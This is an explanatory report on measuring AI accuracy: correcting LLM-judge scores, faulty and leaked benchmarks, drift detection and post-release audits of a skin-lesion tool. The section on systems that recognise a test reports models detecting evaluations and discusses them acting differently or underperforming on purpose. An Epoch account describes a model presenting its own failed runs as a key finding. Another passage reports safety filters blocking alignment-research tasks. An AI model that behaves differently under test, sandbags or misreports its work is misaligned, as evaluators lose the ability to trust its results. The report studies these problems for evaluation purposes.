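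The grader also has a sensitivity, the share of right answers it accepts, and a specificity, the share of wrong answers it rejects. The accepted answers include some wrong ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader's sensitivity is 98% and its specificity is 70%, the true rate is (0.91 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.70 − 1), or 89.7%, so the assistant fails.

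| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 879 | 18 | 897 |
| Wrong answers | 31 | 72 | 103 |
| Total | 910 | 90 | 1,000 |

With this grader, the assistant would need an observed rate of 91.2% to show a true rate of 90%. A strict grader instead understates accuracy. If it accepted only 90% of right answers and rejected 95% of wrong ones, an assistant that was right 95% of the time would score 86% and fail. When sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and the formula would divide by zero.

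Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models and warns that developers usually report the raw rate with no interval at all. To measure the grader, people and the grader both score a separate set of answers, called the calibration set. That set is also a sample, so the interval has to allow for luck in the calibration set as well as in the test. A standard approximation is

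standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *t*²*a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *t*)²*b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀) / (*a* + *b* − 1)

where *p* is the observed rate on *n* answers, *t* the corrected rate, *a* and *b* the grader's sensitivity and specificity, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ the numbers of right and wrong answers in the calibration set. With 100 of each, the standard error is 2.4 points and the 95% interval runs from about 85% to 94%. The raw score had a much narrower interval, from 89.2% to 92.8%, but around the wrong value. On this evidence the company can't tell whether the assistant meets the 90% minimum.

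Most of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the grader's sensitivity, even though 98% looks more reassuring than its other figure. Nearly nine in ten answers are right, so a small error in that estimate affects almost the whole test. Checking the grader on 500 right answers instead of 100 would narrow the interval from ±4.7 points to ±3.4.

### Prediction-powered inference

A second method starts from the grader's average and adjusts it by the average mistake that people find in a random sample. Statisticians call it prediction-powered inference:

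estimate = grader's rate on all answers + (people's rate − grader's rate) on the sample

Suppose the grader accepts 91% of 1,000 answers. People then check another 200 random answers that the grader has also scored, and find that it wrongly accepted six and wrongly rejected three. The adjustment is (3 − 6)/200, or −1.5 points, which lowers the estimate to 89.5%. The 95% interval extends 3.4 points in each direction. Using only the 200 answers that people checked, the interval would have extended 4.2 points, so the grader narrowed it about as much as another 100 human checks would have. A better grader would narrow the interval more, while a poor one could widen it, though some versions of the method give a poor grader less weight.

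The sample must be random and come from the same kind of answers as the rest of the test. But the formula with sensitivity and specificity allows a calibration set with any mix of right and wrong answers, as long as the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on that set as on the test. Both methods treat the human verdicts as correct.

The grader's error rates may also change between versions of the assistant. Suppose both versions are right 90% of the time, but the new one writes its wrong answers more persuasively, so the grader rejects only 50% of them instead of 70%. The observed rate rises from 91.2% to 93.2%. If the company corrects the new rate with the old version's calibration set, it gets 92.9% and concludes that accuracy improved by almost three points when it hasn't changed.

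*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises developers not to share a calibration set between models by default. Under its checklist, developers should report whether a score is raw or corrected, how large the calibration set was, which sources of random variation the interval covers, and how good the grader is. When comparing two models, they should also report how much the grader's sensitivity plus specificity differs between them. A large difference is a strong warning against sharing a calibration set. When two models are nearly tied, even a modest bias that remains after correction can make the worse one look better, so a gate with a one-point non-inferiority margin needs a separate calibration set for each version.

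### Faulty questions and leaked answers

Automatic tests don't rely on a grader's judgement, but someone still has to write them. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems, was for a time the usual way to compare how well AI systems write software. Each problem comes from a bug in one of 12 public software projects. The model reads the bug report and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. Three engineers reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

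In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In 49 problems, the tests required details that the bug report didn't mention. One test, for example, required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that gave the function another name failed. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the report didn't describe. For example, one report described a single bug, but the tests covered three.

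The 59.4% applies only to problems that a good model had trouble with, and most of the other 362 may be fine. But the 82 faulty problems alone are 16% of the whole benchmark, so a programmer who fixed every bug as described, without guessing the unstated requirements, could score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

A model can pass a faulty test if it has seen the answer. The bugs and their repairs are public, and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which would add six points to its score. In one case, its written reasoning referred to release notes that mentioned the missing detail. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. All three could reproduce the original repair or exact wording for some problems. Gemini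 did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number.

This evidence doesn't show how many points each model gained from memory. Faulty tests lower scores but leaked answers raise them, so adding back the 16% for faulty tests isn't enough to correct a score. Leaked answers also help most on the faulty problems, so a model's score depends partly on what its training data included.

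At the time, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder leaks. It also advised developers to keep tests behind passwords or mark them with a unique string of text so that others can filter them out of training data. Faulty benchmarks are common. The research group Epoch AI reviews benchmarks, and its page *SWE-bench Verified* labels that one "Flawed". Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that three of the four other benchmarks Epoch AI graded in October 2026 were flawed, and that four more lacked enough information for a verdict.

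Test photographs could leak into the training data without the skin tool's maker knowing. If the maker builds on a model that another company trained on images from the internet, those images may include photographs from public medical archives, with their diagnoses. The safest test photographs are unpublished ones that the clinics took after the training data was complete.

A company should also check the diagnoses in its test set, including those for lesions the tool appears to have classified correctly. If it reviews only the tool's apparent errors, it will mostly find mistakes whose correction raises the score. Suppose the tool flags 1,196 of 1,300 melanomas, or 92%. Experts re-examine the 104 misses and find that 13 were harmless, so sensitivity rises to 92.9%. If they also re-examined the unflagged lesions labelled harmless and found 30 melanomas, sensitivity would fall to 90.8%.

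### Systems that recognise a test

Language models can often tell whether they are being tested because they get far more context than a photograph of a lesion provides. Such a photograph doesn't normally reveal whether it comes from a test or a clinic. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports on its test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

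Recognising a test is harmless if the model then behaves as it would otherwise. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that Anthropic has reported much more about whether models recognise tests than about whether this changes their behaviour. Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that it treated a situation as a test, and found signs linked to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts from its behaviour audits, up from 36% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema found little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, these choices differed from what the model would have done in ordinary use.

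Different behavior during testing is a much more serious problem for tests of conduct than for tests of accuracy. A model that would leak a customer's data can refrain during a test, which makes the result almost useless to the company. Testing can't make a model produce the right dose of a drug if it doesn't know it. A model might still make more effort during a test, checking its sources twice when a question looks like an exam but answering from memory when a busy doctor asks. It could also do worse on purpose, for instance to avoid consequences it expected from a high score. For most accuracy tests that seems less likely than extra care, so the more plausible error is a score that is slightly too high.

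The company can measure the effect by asking the same 500 questions once as a tidy exam and once as doctors write them, with typing errors and irrelevant details. If the assistant answers 20 questions correctly only in the exam form and five only in the ordinary form, its accuracy is three points lower on ordinary questions, with a 95% interval from about one to five points. Part of that difference may come from the untidy writing rather than from the model detecting a test, but the company needs to know about a difference from either cause. The model may also detect a test in both forms. Real questions collected during shadow running avoid that problem, as long as the company leaves them as the doctors wrote them.

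### Benchmark scores and Epoch AI's own work

Many companies choose which language model to buy partly from published benchmark results. Epoch AI combines such results into an index and has also tested models on tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compares six models on these tasks, with their work graded by hand. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are about level on the index, but on Epoch's own tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

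Each percentage is the share of the requirements for a human employee's work that the AI met. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, an account of the previous round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that a score of 65% still means the task failed. In that round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models and allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone would have to notice the mistake and redo the analysis, however many other requirements the report met.

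Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark results differ from performance at work. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and they often aim to separate new models from old ones rather than to compare models with people. Developers sometimes train for the benchmark. A model with a higher overall index score can also be weaker in a particular area. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering.

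Epoch's October round had only 11 tasks, so one or two bad results could move an average by several points. Epoch had also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Removing it makes the models look worse than they would across all the work the staff do.

A different set of work tasks even reversed the order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 very difficult tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. Both lost points because their safety filters blocked some tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment research. Kan and colleagues also published a ranking without those fields and consider either ranking defensible. A company that wants to use a model in one of those fields should count the blocked tasks as failures, because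 its staff would get no answer. It should also run both models on a sample of its own work with the filters on.

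## What can monitoring detect without knowing the right answers?

Once the skin tool is in use, its maker receives photographs and scores every day, but few diagnoses. A flagged patient may wait weeks for a laboratory result, and many unflagged patients never get one. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on workshops and a literature review, lists the lack of correct answers and the difficulty of detecting drift among the barriers to monitoring. The maker can still compare new photographs and scores with those from the release test and estimate accuracy from them, but every such estimate depends on an assumption about what has changed.

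### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change after release in the inputs, in how common the outcomes are, or in the relation between inputs and outcomes. For example, the inputs drift when clinics buy new cameras and the photographs become sharper or bluer. The tool may work just as well on the new photographs, or much worse. Statisticians call a change in the inputs covariate shift if the chance of each outcome for a given input stays the same. Under covariate shift, a photograph that used to mean a 5% risk of melanoma still does.

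The outcomes drift when melanoma becomes twice as common, perhaps because the clinics start seeing older patients. If melanomas and harmless lesions each look the same as before, this is label shift. An average week changes as follows:

| Per 1,000 lesions | 2% melanomas | 4% melanomas |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found | 18.4 | 36.8 |
| Melanomas missed | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| False alarms | 196 | 192 |
| All flags | 214.4 | 228.8 |
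| Share of flags that are melanomas | 8.6% | 16.1% |

Sensitivity is still 92% and specificity 80%, so the company's declaration remains true. But a flagged case is now almost twice as likely to be melanoma, and the tool misses twice as many melanomas. The scores are also no longer correct probabilities. If a score of 5% was right before, the true risk at that score is now almost 10%. A company that chose a cut-off of 5% because it considered a miss as bad as 19 false alarms should now lower it to about 2.5%, but that would push specificity below the declared 80%.

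A change in the diagnostic standard causes concept drift, which is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Suppose pathologists decide that five lesions a week they used to call harmless are early melanomas, and the tool flags two of the five. It now finds 20.4 of 25 melanomas a week, so its sensitivity has fallen to 82%. Because every photograph, score and flag is the same as before, no detector that uses only photographs and scores can reveal the drop.

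### Comparing old data with new

Banks have a similar problem, because they may wait a year to learn whether a new borrower will default. Many use the population stability index (PSI), which sorts cases into groups and compares each group's share then and now:

PSI = sum over all groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

For the skin tool, the groups could be types of camera:

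| Camera | At release | This month | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older phone | 50% | 30% | 0.10 |
| Newer phone | 40% | 50% | 0.02 |
| Dermatoscope | 10% | 20% | 0.07 |

The total is 0.19. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large change, so 0.19 is worth a closer look.

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, point out that the values to expect by chance depend on the number of cases and groups, which the rule ignores. With ten equal groups and 50 lesions, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 0.2. With 1,000 lesions it gives less than 0.01. The index is also infinite if a group is empty, and it does not measure the effect of a change on the predictions. If the company applied it to the shares of flagged and unflagged lesions,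 a doubling of melanoma would give a PSI of only 0.001.

Two-sample tests replace the rule of thumb by calculating how often chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test works on a single number per case, such as the tool's score. For every possible score, it compares the share of old lesions at or below that score with the share of new lesions, and it uses the largest gap as the measure of the difference.

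Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many numbers at once, for example a photograph compressed to a few dozen values. It starts with a measure of similarity, which is 1 for identical photographs and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = average similarity of two old photographs + average similarity of two new ones − 2 × average similarity of an old and a new one

If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and the result is near zero. To judge a larger result, the company randomly mixes the old and new photographs many times and counts how often the mixed groups differ as much as the original groups did.

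The company can also train a classifier to tell old photographs from new ones and test it on photographs held back from training. If half of 1,000 test photographs are new, guessing would be right about 50% of the time, and accuracy above 52.6% would be statistically significant. The company can then look at the photographs the classifier scores as most likely to be new, and may see that they come from one clinic with a dirty lens.

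Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared such detectors on handwritten digits and small photographs of objects. They altered some or all of the new images and counted how often each detector noticed. The best detector overall applied Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests to the outputs of the model that was already classifying the images. This is convenient for the skin tool's maker, which stores the scores anyway. The detector's success rates varied widely:

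| Change | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong rotation, shift and zoom | 70% | 97% | 100% |
| Slight rotation, shift and zoom | 30% | 70% | 93% |
| Fewer images of one class | 7% | 40% | 70% |
| Slight noise | 3% | 10% | 10% |

The clinics send 1,000 photographs a week, so the company could expect to notice a badly misaligned camera within days. It would be much harder to notice a change in how common melanoma is.

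More frequent checks bring more false alarms. If the company tests ten quantities every week at the usual 5% significance level, it will get about 26 false alarms a year. It can reduce these to about one by using a 0.2% level, but it will then miss more real changes. Alternatively, it can use a sequential test designed for repeated checks.

### Alarms without harm, and harm without alarms

Some changes that detectors find have no effect on accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one side and tested it on photographs taken from the other. The detectors correctly found a difference, but the classifier was just as accurate on the second set. The detectors also found a significant difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which are supposed to be a random split. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly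 to the right, which didn't affect accuracy either.

The opposite error is more dangerous for the skin tool. Only 2% of lesions are melanomas, so even a large change in how the tool scores them barely affects the overall distribution of scores. If the tool stopped flagging melanomas, the gap measured by a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would be at most two percentage points. With 1,000 new lesions and a large reference set, the test needs a gap of about 4.3 points to raise an alarm. Detecting this failure would probably take more than a month of photographs.

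Counting flags is no better over short periods. If sensitivity fell from 92% to 77%, the tool would flag three fewer lesions a week, but the weekly count typically varies by about 13 in either direction by chance. Drift detection therefore works best for changes that affect most photographs, such as a new camera or a faulty cropping step. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* that drift detection does not adequately measure how a shift affects performance, and they propose estimating performance directly.

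### Estimating accuracy from confidence

The simplest estimate uses the scores as probabilities. If unflagged lesions have an average score of 0.2%, then 785.6 of them should include about 1.6 melanomas. This works only while the scores are calibrated on the new photographs, and drift can ruin that calibration. Neural networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, so the estimate tends to be too low after drift, when the company needs a warning.

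Average thresholded confidence (ATC), introduced by Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, does not need calibrated probabilities. The skin tool's maker would use it as follows:

1. Run the tool on diagnosed photographs from before release and calculate plain accuracy, here about 80%.
2. Record the tool's confidence in each answer, meaning the probability it assigned to that answer.
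3. Find the confidence level that exactly 80% of the answers exceed.
4. Run the tool on new, undiagnosed photographs and count the share of answers above that level. If it is 76%, the estimated accuracy is 76%.

The method requires only that the share of answers above the level match the share of correct answers, both before and after the change. The answers above the level need not be the correct ones. The method can fail if a new camera makes the tool wrong more often without lowering its confidence scores.

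The company needs more than plain accuracy, which barely reflects how many melanomas are missed. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) set one confidence level for flagged cases and another for unflagged ones. They use these levels to estimate separately how many flags and how many non-flags are right, then rebuild the whole confusion matrix from those estimates.

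When a disease is rare, a small error in the estimated share of unflagged cases that are harmless can greatly change the estimated sensitivity. For the skin tool, 99.8% of unflagged lesions are harmless. If the company's estimate of that share were half a point too low, it would estimate 5.5 missed melanomas a week instead of 1.6, and a sensitivity of 77% instead of 92%. An estimate accurate only to within half a point therefore can't be used to check whether the tool meets a 90% minimum.

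### Weights, label-shift correction and disagreement

If the company is willing to assume covariate shift, it can reweight the old photographs to match the new ones, as in the earlier example with subtle melanomas, but without having to know which feature has changed. The classifier that tells old photographs from new can find the differences by itself. Kivimäki (2025), in *Confidence-based monitoring*, a set of slides on the method that Białek and colleagues propose, gives the weight as

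weight = (number of old cases / number of new cases) × *h* / (1 − *h*)

where *h* is the classifier's probability that a case is new. With equal numbers of each, an old photograph that looks 75% likely to be new counts three times. The method uses these weights to recalibrate the scores, then estimates accuracy from the recalibrated scores. Like any reweighting, it can't correct for anything missing from the old data.

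Label-shift correction instead assumes that melanomas and harmless lesions look the same as before and only their proportions have changed. It uses the formula that corrects for an imperfect grader, with the share of lesions flagged as the observed rate and the share of melanomas as the true rate. If the tool flags 22.88% of lesions, the estimated share of melanomas is (0.2288 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.92 + 0.80 − 1), or 4%. With one week of data, the 95% interval would run from about 0.4% to 7.6%, but a year's data would narrow it to about half a percentage point either way. For systems with more than two answers, the same calculation uses the full confusion matrix, which must be invertible. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) gives a condition that guarantees this. For the skin tool, the condition is that it must not flag melanomas and harmless lesions equally often.

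The correction helps clinics plan, since it shows how many flagged patients are likely to have melanoma. It can't verify the declared accuracy, because the formula uses the old sensitivity and specificity.

The company can also estimate the error rate by training two models on the same data, with different random starting points, and measuring how often they disagree on new cases. This estimate assumes that the models rarely make the same mistake, or at least that shared mistakes are balanced by cases where they disagree but one is right. If both have learned to associate rulers with melanoma, they will agree on wrong answers at a clinic that doesn't use rulers.

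An outside model might not share that fault. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the predictions of the model under test with those of a foundation model, a large general-purpose model trained on other data, and measures how closely the tested model agrees with the combination. Its estimates were consistently better than those of earlier methods across a range of datasets. For the skin tool, the quality of the estimate would depend largely on how well the outside model recognises melanoma, and if it did so very well, the company might prefer to use that model in the product.

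### The same flags, three different accuracies

Suppose the company sees flags rise from 214 to 229 a week and has no diagnoses. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Melanomas | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of flags that are melanomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma is twice as common | 40 | 92% | 80% | 16% |
| More lesions look suspicious, but the risk for each appearance is unchanged | 21 | 93% | 79% | 9% |
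| A new camera hides melanomas and causes false alarms | 20 | 46% | 78% | 4% |

Label-shift correction would lead the company to the top row whichever explanation was true. If the camera was the cause, the company would announce that melanoma had doubled while its tool was missing 11 melanomas a week.

The photographs contain more information than the number of flags, and might rule out one of these explanations. But Garg and colleagues proved that even perfect knowledge of the old cases, their diagnoses and all the new inputs is not enough, in general, to work out accuracy on the new cases. The company also has to know how likely each new photograph is to show melanoma, which the photographs alone don't reveal. An assumption such as covariate shift or label shift supplies the missing information. The two assumptions give different accuracies for the same data, so a method that relies on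 one gives the wrong accuracy when the other holds.

Checking which assumption holds usually requires some diagnoses or outside knowledge, such as a record of when each clinic changed its cameras. Several things can also change at once. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most work on performance estimation makes strong assumptions about the source of a change, and considers cases where the population changes while the data also develop faults.

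### How large the errors are

Garg and colleagues compared methods on many datasets by hiding the correct answers, estimating accuracy and then checking. A selection of their results shows the average error in percentage points:

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects, from new image collections | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Product reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
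| Animals, including kinds absent from training | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

ATC did best in each of these tests, but its error was still 11 points when the new data contained unfamiliar kinds of animal. The equivalent for the skin tool would be a type of melanoma missing from its training photographs, which is the case where a reliable warning would be most useful.

Flühmann and colleagues found a similar pattern with three public collections of chest X-rays. Estimates of plain accuracy were off by about 0.7 points on average for new images from the collection used for training, and by about 5 points for images from the other two. When they changed how common a disease was, every method they tried made substantial errors on some metrics.

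They also added white bars to most images that showed the disease, so that the model learned to rely on the bars. As they made the bars misleading in more of the test images, the estimates fell, but by less than the real performance did. A company watching those estimates would have seen that performance had dropped but underestimated by how much.

In the newest test, which is also the most relevant to the skin tool, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort skin lesions into seven types and tried it on images from seven other institutions (*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*). Estimates based on the model's raw confidence were off from its actual accuracy by 20.8 points on average, and ATC's estimates were off by 8.3. The researchers' own method adjusts confidence separately for each type of lesion and averages several estimates, which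 reduced the error to 3.9 points. They chose different combinations of estimates for different tasks and metrics, so a company that has to choose in advance may do somewhat worse.

Even an error of 3.9 points is almost twice the gap between the skin tool's true sensitivity of 92% and the declared 90%, and sensitivity is harder to estimate than accuracy. The new method's average error for sensitivity was about 16 points across skin lesions and two sets of everyday images, so a tool with an estimated sensitivity of 92% could well have a true sensitivity of 76%.

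### What an alarm is worth

The company can prove some faults without knowing the correct diagnosis. If a clinic's photographs arrive completely black, or the software crops out the lesion, the company knows that the tool can't work on them and should fix the problem at once. Most alarms are weaker evidence, but they justify having a dermatologist review a sample of recent cases, and they help the company decide which clinic or camera to examine first.

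Li and colleagues recommend a manual review or more labelled cases when estimated performance falls below the acceptance threshold, confidence measures disagree strongly, or the estimated proportions of the outcomes have changed a lot. The company should write such triggers into its monitoring plan before release and name who must respond. It will have to justify the thresholds for these triggers itself, because participants in the NIST workshops said that trusted standards for monitoring methods are lacking.

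Rabanser and colleagues suggest finding the correct answers for the cases that look most unlike the old data. If the model does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. This is an efficient way to find a fault, such as a camera that is causing false alarms. But it couldn't show the company that sensitivity is still above 90%, because if 2% of lesions are melanomas, a sample of 50 would contain about one, and unusual photographs don't represent all patients.

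The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence. The best detector in *Failing Loudly* found 70% of the simulated changes with 1,000 images. If real changes were equally easy to find, a week without an alarm would cut the odds that one had occurred to about a third of what they were before. It would provide no evidence about a new diagnostic standard, and very little about a fault that affects only melanomas. A company that cites a year without alarms as proof of its declared sensitivity is assuming that nothing important changed, which is what it was supposed to check. To test the declared sensitivity, it needs diagnoses from current patients, including some whose lesions the tool did not flag.

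## How is accuracy measured after release?

After release, the skin tool's maker can still measure accuracy by comparing the tool's answers with correct diagnoses, which engineers call labels. The company chose which lesions to label before release, but in the clinics the tool's answers largely determine which patients get a diagnosis.

### Which diagnoses arrive

Suppose the clinics biopsy a lesion only if the tool has flagged it. The company then learns about the 18.4 melanomas a week the tool finds, but not about the 1.6 it misses. If it calculated sensitivity from these diagnoses, it would get 100%, because every diagnosed melanoma is one the tool flagged. It would still get 100% if the tool began to miss half of all melanomas. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

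The error in specificity is much smaller. If the company assumed that all unflagged lesions were harmless, it would calculate a specificity of 80.03% instead of 80%.

The number of melanomas found each week is weak evidence of the tool's sensitivity. If sensitivity fell to 85%, the tool would find 17 a week on average instead of 18.4, but the weekly number typically varies by about four up or down by chance. It also falls when melanoma becomes rarer.

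The company learns of some misses months later, when a lesion has grown and the patient returns. This count is incomplete because patients may go to a different clinic or never come back. The company also can't always tell whether a melanoma diagnosed after a year was already there in the photograph.

Delayed results also distort the figures for flagged lesions. Suppose a dermatologist clears most harmless lesions the same day, while the laboratory takes three weeks to confirm a melanoma. The latest figures would include most of the false alarms but hardly any melanomas, and the tool would seem to be getting worse. The company should calculate each week's figures only when nearly all the results for that week's patients have arrived, even though this delays every warning by three weeks.

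### Auditing unflagged lesions

To find missed melanomas, the company could ask the clinics to choose a random tenth of the unflagged lesions, about 79 a week, for a dermatologist to examine. One unflagged lesion in 491 is a melanoma, so about 4,100 examinations a year would find about eight.

Each audited lesion represents ten unflagged ones, so the company multiplies the misses by ten:

estimated sensitivity = melanomas flagged / (melanomas flagged + 10 × misses found in the audit)

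If the tool flags 957 melanomas in a year and the audit finds eight more, each counted as ten, the estimated sensitivity is 957/1,037, or 92.3%. Without that weighting, the company would get 957/965, or 99.2%. Every unflagged lesion has the same chance of being selected for the audit, so the weighted number of misses is correct on average, and the sensitivity estimate is very nearly so.

The estimate is also very uncertain because it depends on only eight cases. Its 95% interval runs from about 86% to 97%, so after a year of audits the company still couldn't tell whether the tool meets the declared 90%. Diagnosing every lesion would narrow the interval to between about 90% and 94%, but it would mean examining almost 41,000 unflagged lesions.

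The company can improve the audit by sampling the more suspicious lesions at a higher rate. Suppose the highest-scoring fifth of the unflagged lesions contains 80% of the misses. With the same number of examinations, the company could audit a quarter of that fifth and a sixteenth of the rest, weighting each miss it finds by 4 in the first group and 16 in the second. The audit would find about 18 melanomas a year instead of eight, and the interval would shrink from about ±5 points to ±4.

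Concentrating the audit further would be a mistake. If the company audited 40% of the top-scoring fifth of lesions and 2.5% of the rest, the interval would be as wide as with the simple random audit, because each miss found among the low-scoring lesions would count as 40. If it never audited the low-scoring lesions, it couldn't measure the misses there.

The result also depends on how well the auditors recognise melanoma. In a cheap audit, dermatologists would look only at the photographs, but the melanomas that the tool misses are probably difficult for people too. If the dermatologists recognised 60% of them, the audit would find about five a year, and estimated sensitivity would be 95%. A biopsy of every audited lesion would be more reliable, but it is hard to justify when a lesion looks harmless. A second examination after a few months is a reasonable compromise.

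### How long a fall takes to notice

Suppose sensitivity falls from 92% to 85%, and the company immediately receives the correct diagnosis for every lesion. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the fall, it needs this many melanomas:

*n* = ((1.645 × √(0.92 × 0.08) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / 0.07)² ≈ 114

The clinics see 114 melanomas in about six weeks. If laboratory results take another three weeks, the tool will miss about 12 more melanomas than it would have at 92% before the company notices. With audits instead of complete diagnoses, or with a smaller fall, the wait is much longer:

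| Lesions diagnosed | Fall from 92% to 85% | Fall from 92% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6 weeks | 14 months |
| Flagged lesions and a random tenth of the rest | 16 months | 13 years |

A random audit of this size is therefore useful mainly for detecting severe drops in sensitivity. If sensitivity fell to 46%, the audit would detect it in about four weeks. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives the same general relationship for tests that run continuously, where the expected delay is shorter when performance has fallen further.

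The company can make better use of a similar number of examinations by concentrating them after each update. Having every unflagged lesion examined for six weeks takes about 4,700 examinations, not many more than auditing one in ten for a year. This would give the company a good chance of noticing an immediate fall to 85%. It would still need a smaller audit for the rest of the year, since a clinic can change its cameras at any time.

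### Checking every week

The calculation above assumes that the company tests once, after 114 melanomas. If it ran a test on each week's cases, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Staff who receive several false alarms a year may start to ignore the alarms.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is meant for a single check at a time chosen in advance. A company that wants to check accuracy as often as it likes can use a 95% confidence sequence instead. This is a series of intervals, updated as data arrive, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Each interval is wider than an ordinary one.

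The method uses the same kind of bet as the test for new versions described earlier, with a stake that starts at 1 and raises an alarm if it reaches 20. The company multiplies the stake by 0.15/0.08, or 1.875, for each missed melanoma and by 0.85/0.92, or 0.924, for each one found. If sensitivity is still 92%, the gains and losses cancel out on average, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, even if the company checks after every diagnosis. If sensitivity is 85% from the start, the stake reaches 20 after about 120 melanomas on average, so the company would notice the fall in about six weeks.

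This bet works best if the company has guessed the size of the fall correctly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe a more general test, which raises an alarm when

lower bound on the error rate since release > upper bound on the error rate at release + tolerance

The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee holds however the cases change over time, even if labels arrive late and in batches. The company can also replace the right-hand side with a fixed limit, such as the 10% miss rate that its declaration allows.

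The tolerance lets the company ignore harmless drift. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then gave it distorted ones and tested whether its error rate had risen by more than ten percentage points. Only moving the digit within the image consistently set off the alarm, although that distortion looks the mildest to a person. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful.

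The test is slow to detect a late drop in accuracy because it uses the average error rate since release. If the skin tool's sensitivity was 92% for a year and then dropped to 85%, the average would take another 21 weeks to fall to 90%, even with perfect data. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm as soon as any test detects a drop. This procedure will eventually raise a false alarm, so its guarantee covers only the average time until that happens.

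### Replacing some of the labels

Monitoring would take much less work if a second model could predict the first one's mistakes. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapt Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to use such a model. They train it on labelled cases from before release and choose a level of predicted error above which most cases have large errors. After release, they track the share of cases above that level and raise an alarm when it has clearly risen.

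They compared this with simply putting the estimated errors into the original test, first on thousands of artificial changes and then on US census data. For the census data, they trained models on one state's 2014 data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then applied them to other states and later years.

| Data | What the test tracks | Harmful changes detected | Share of alarms that were false |
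|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial changes | Share of cases with high estimated error | 83% | 11% |
| Artificial changes | Average estimated error | 67% | 41% |
| US census | Share of cases with high estimated error | 48% | 1.9% |
| US census | Average estimated error | 1% | 19% |

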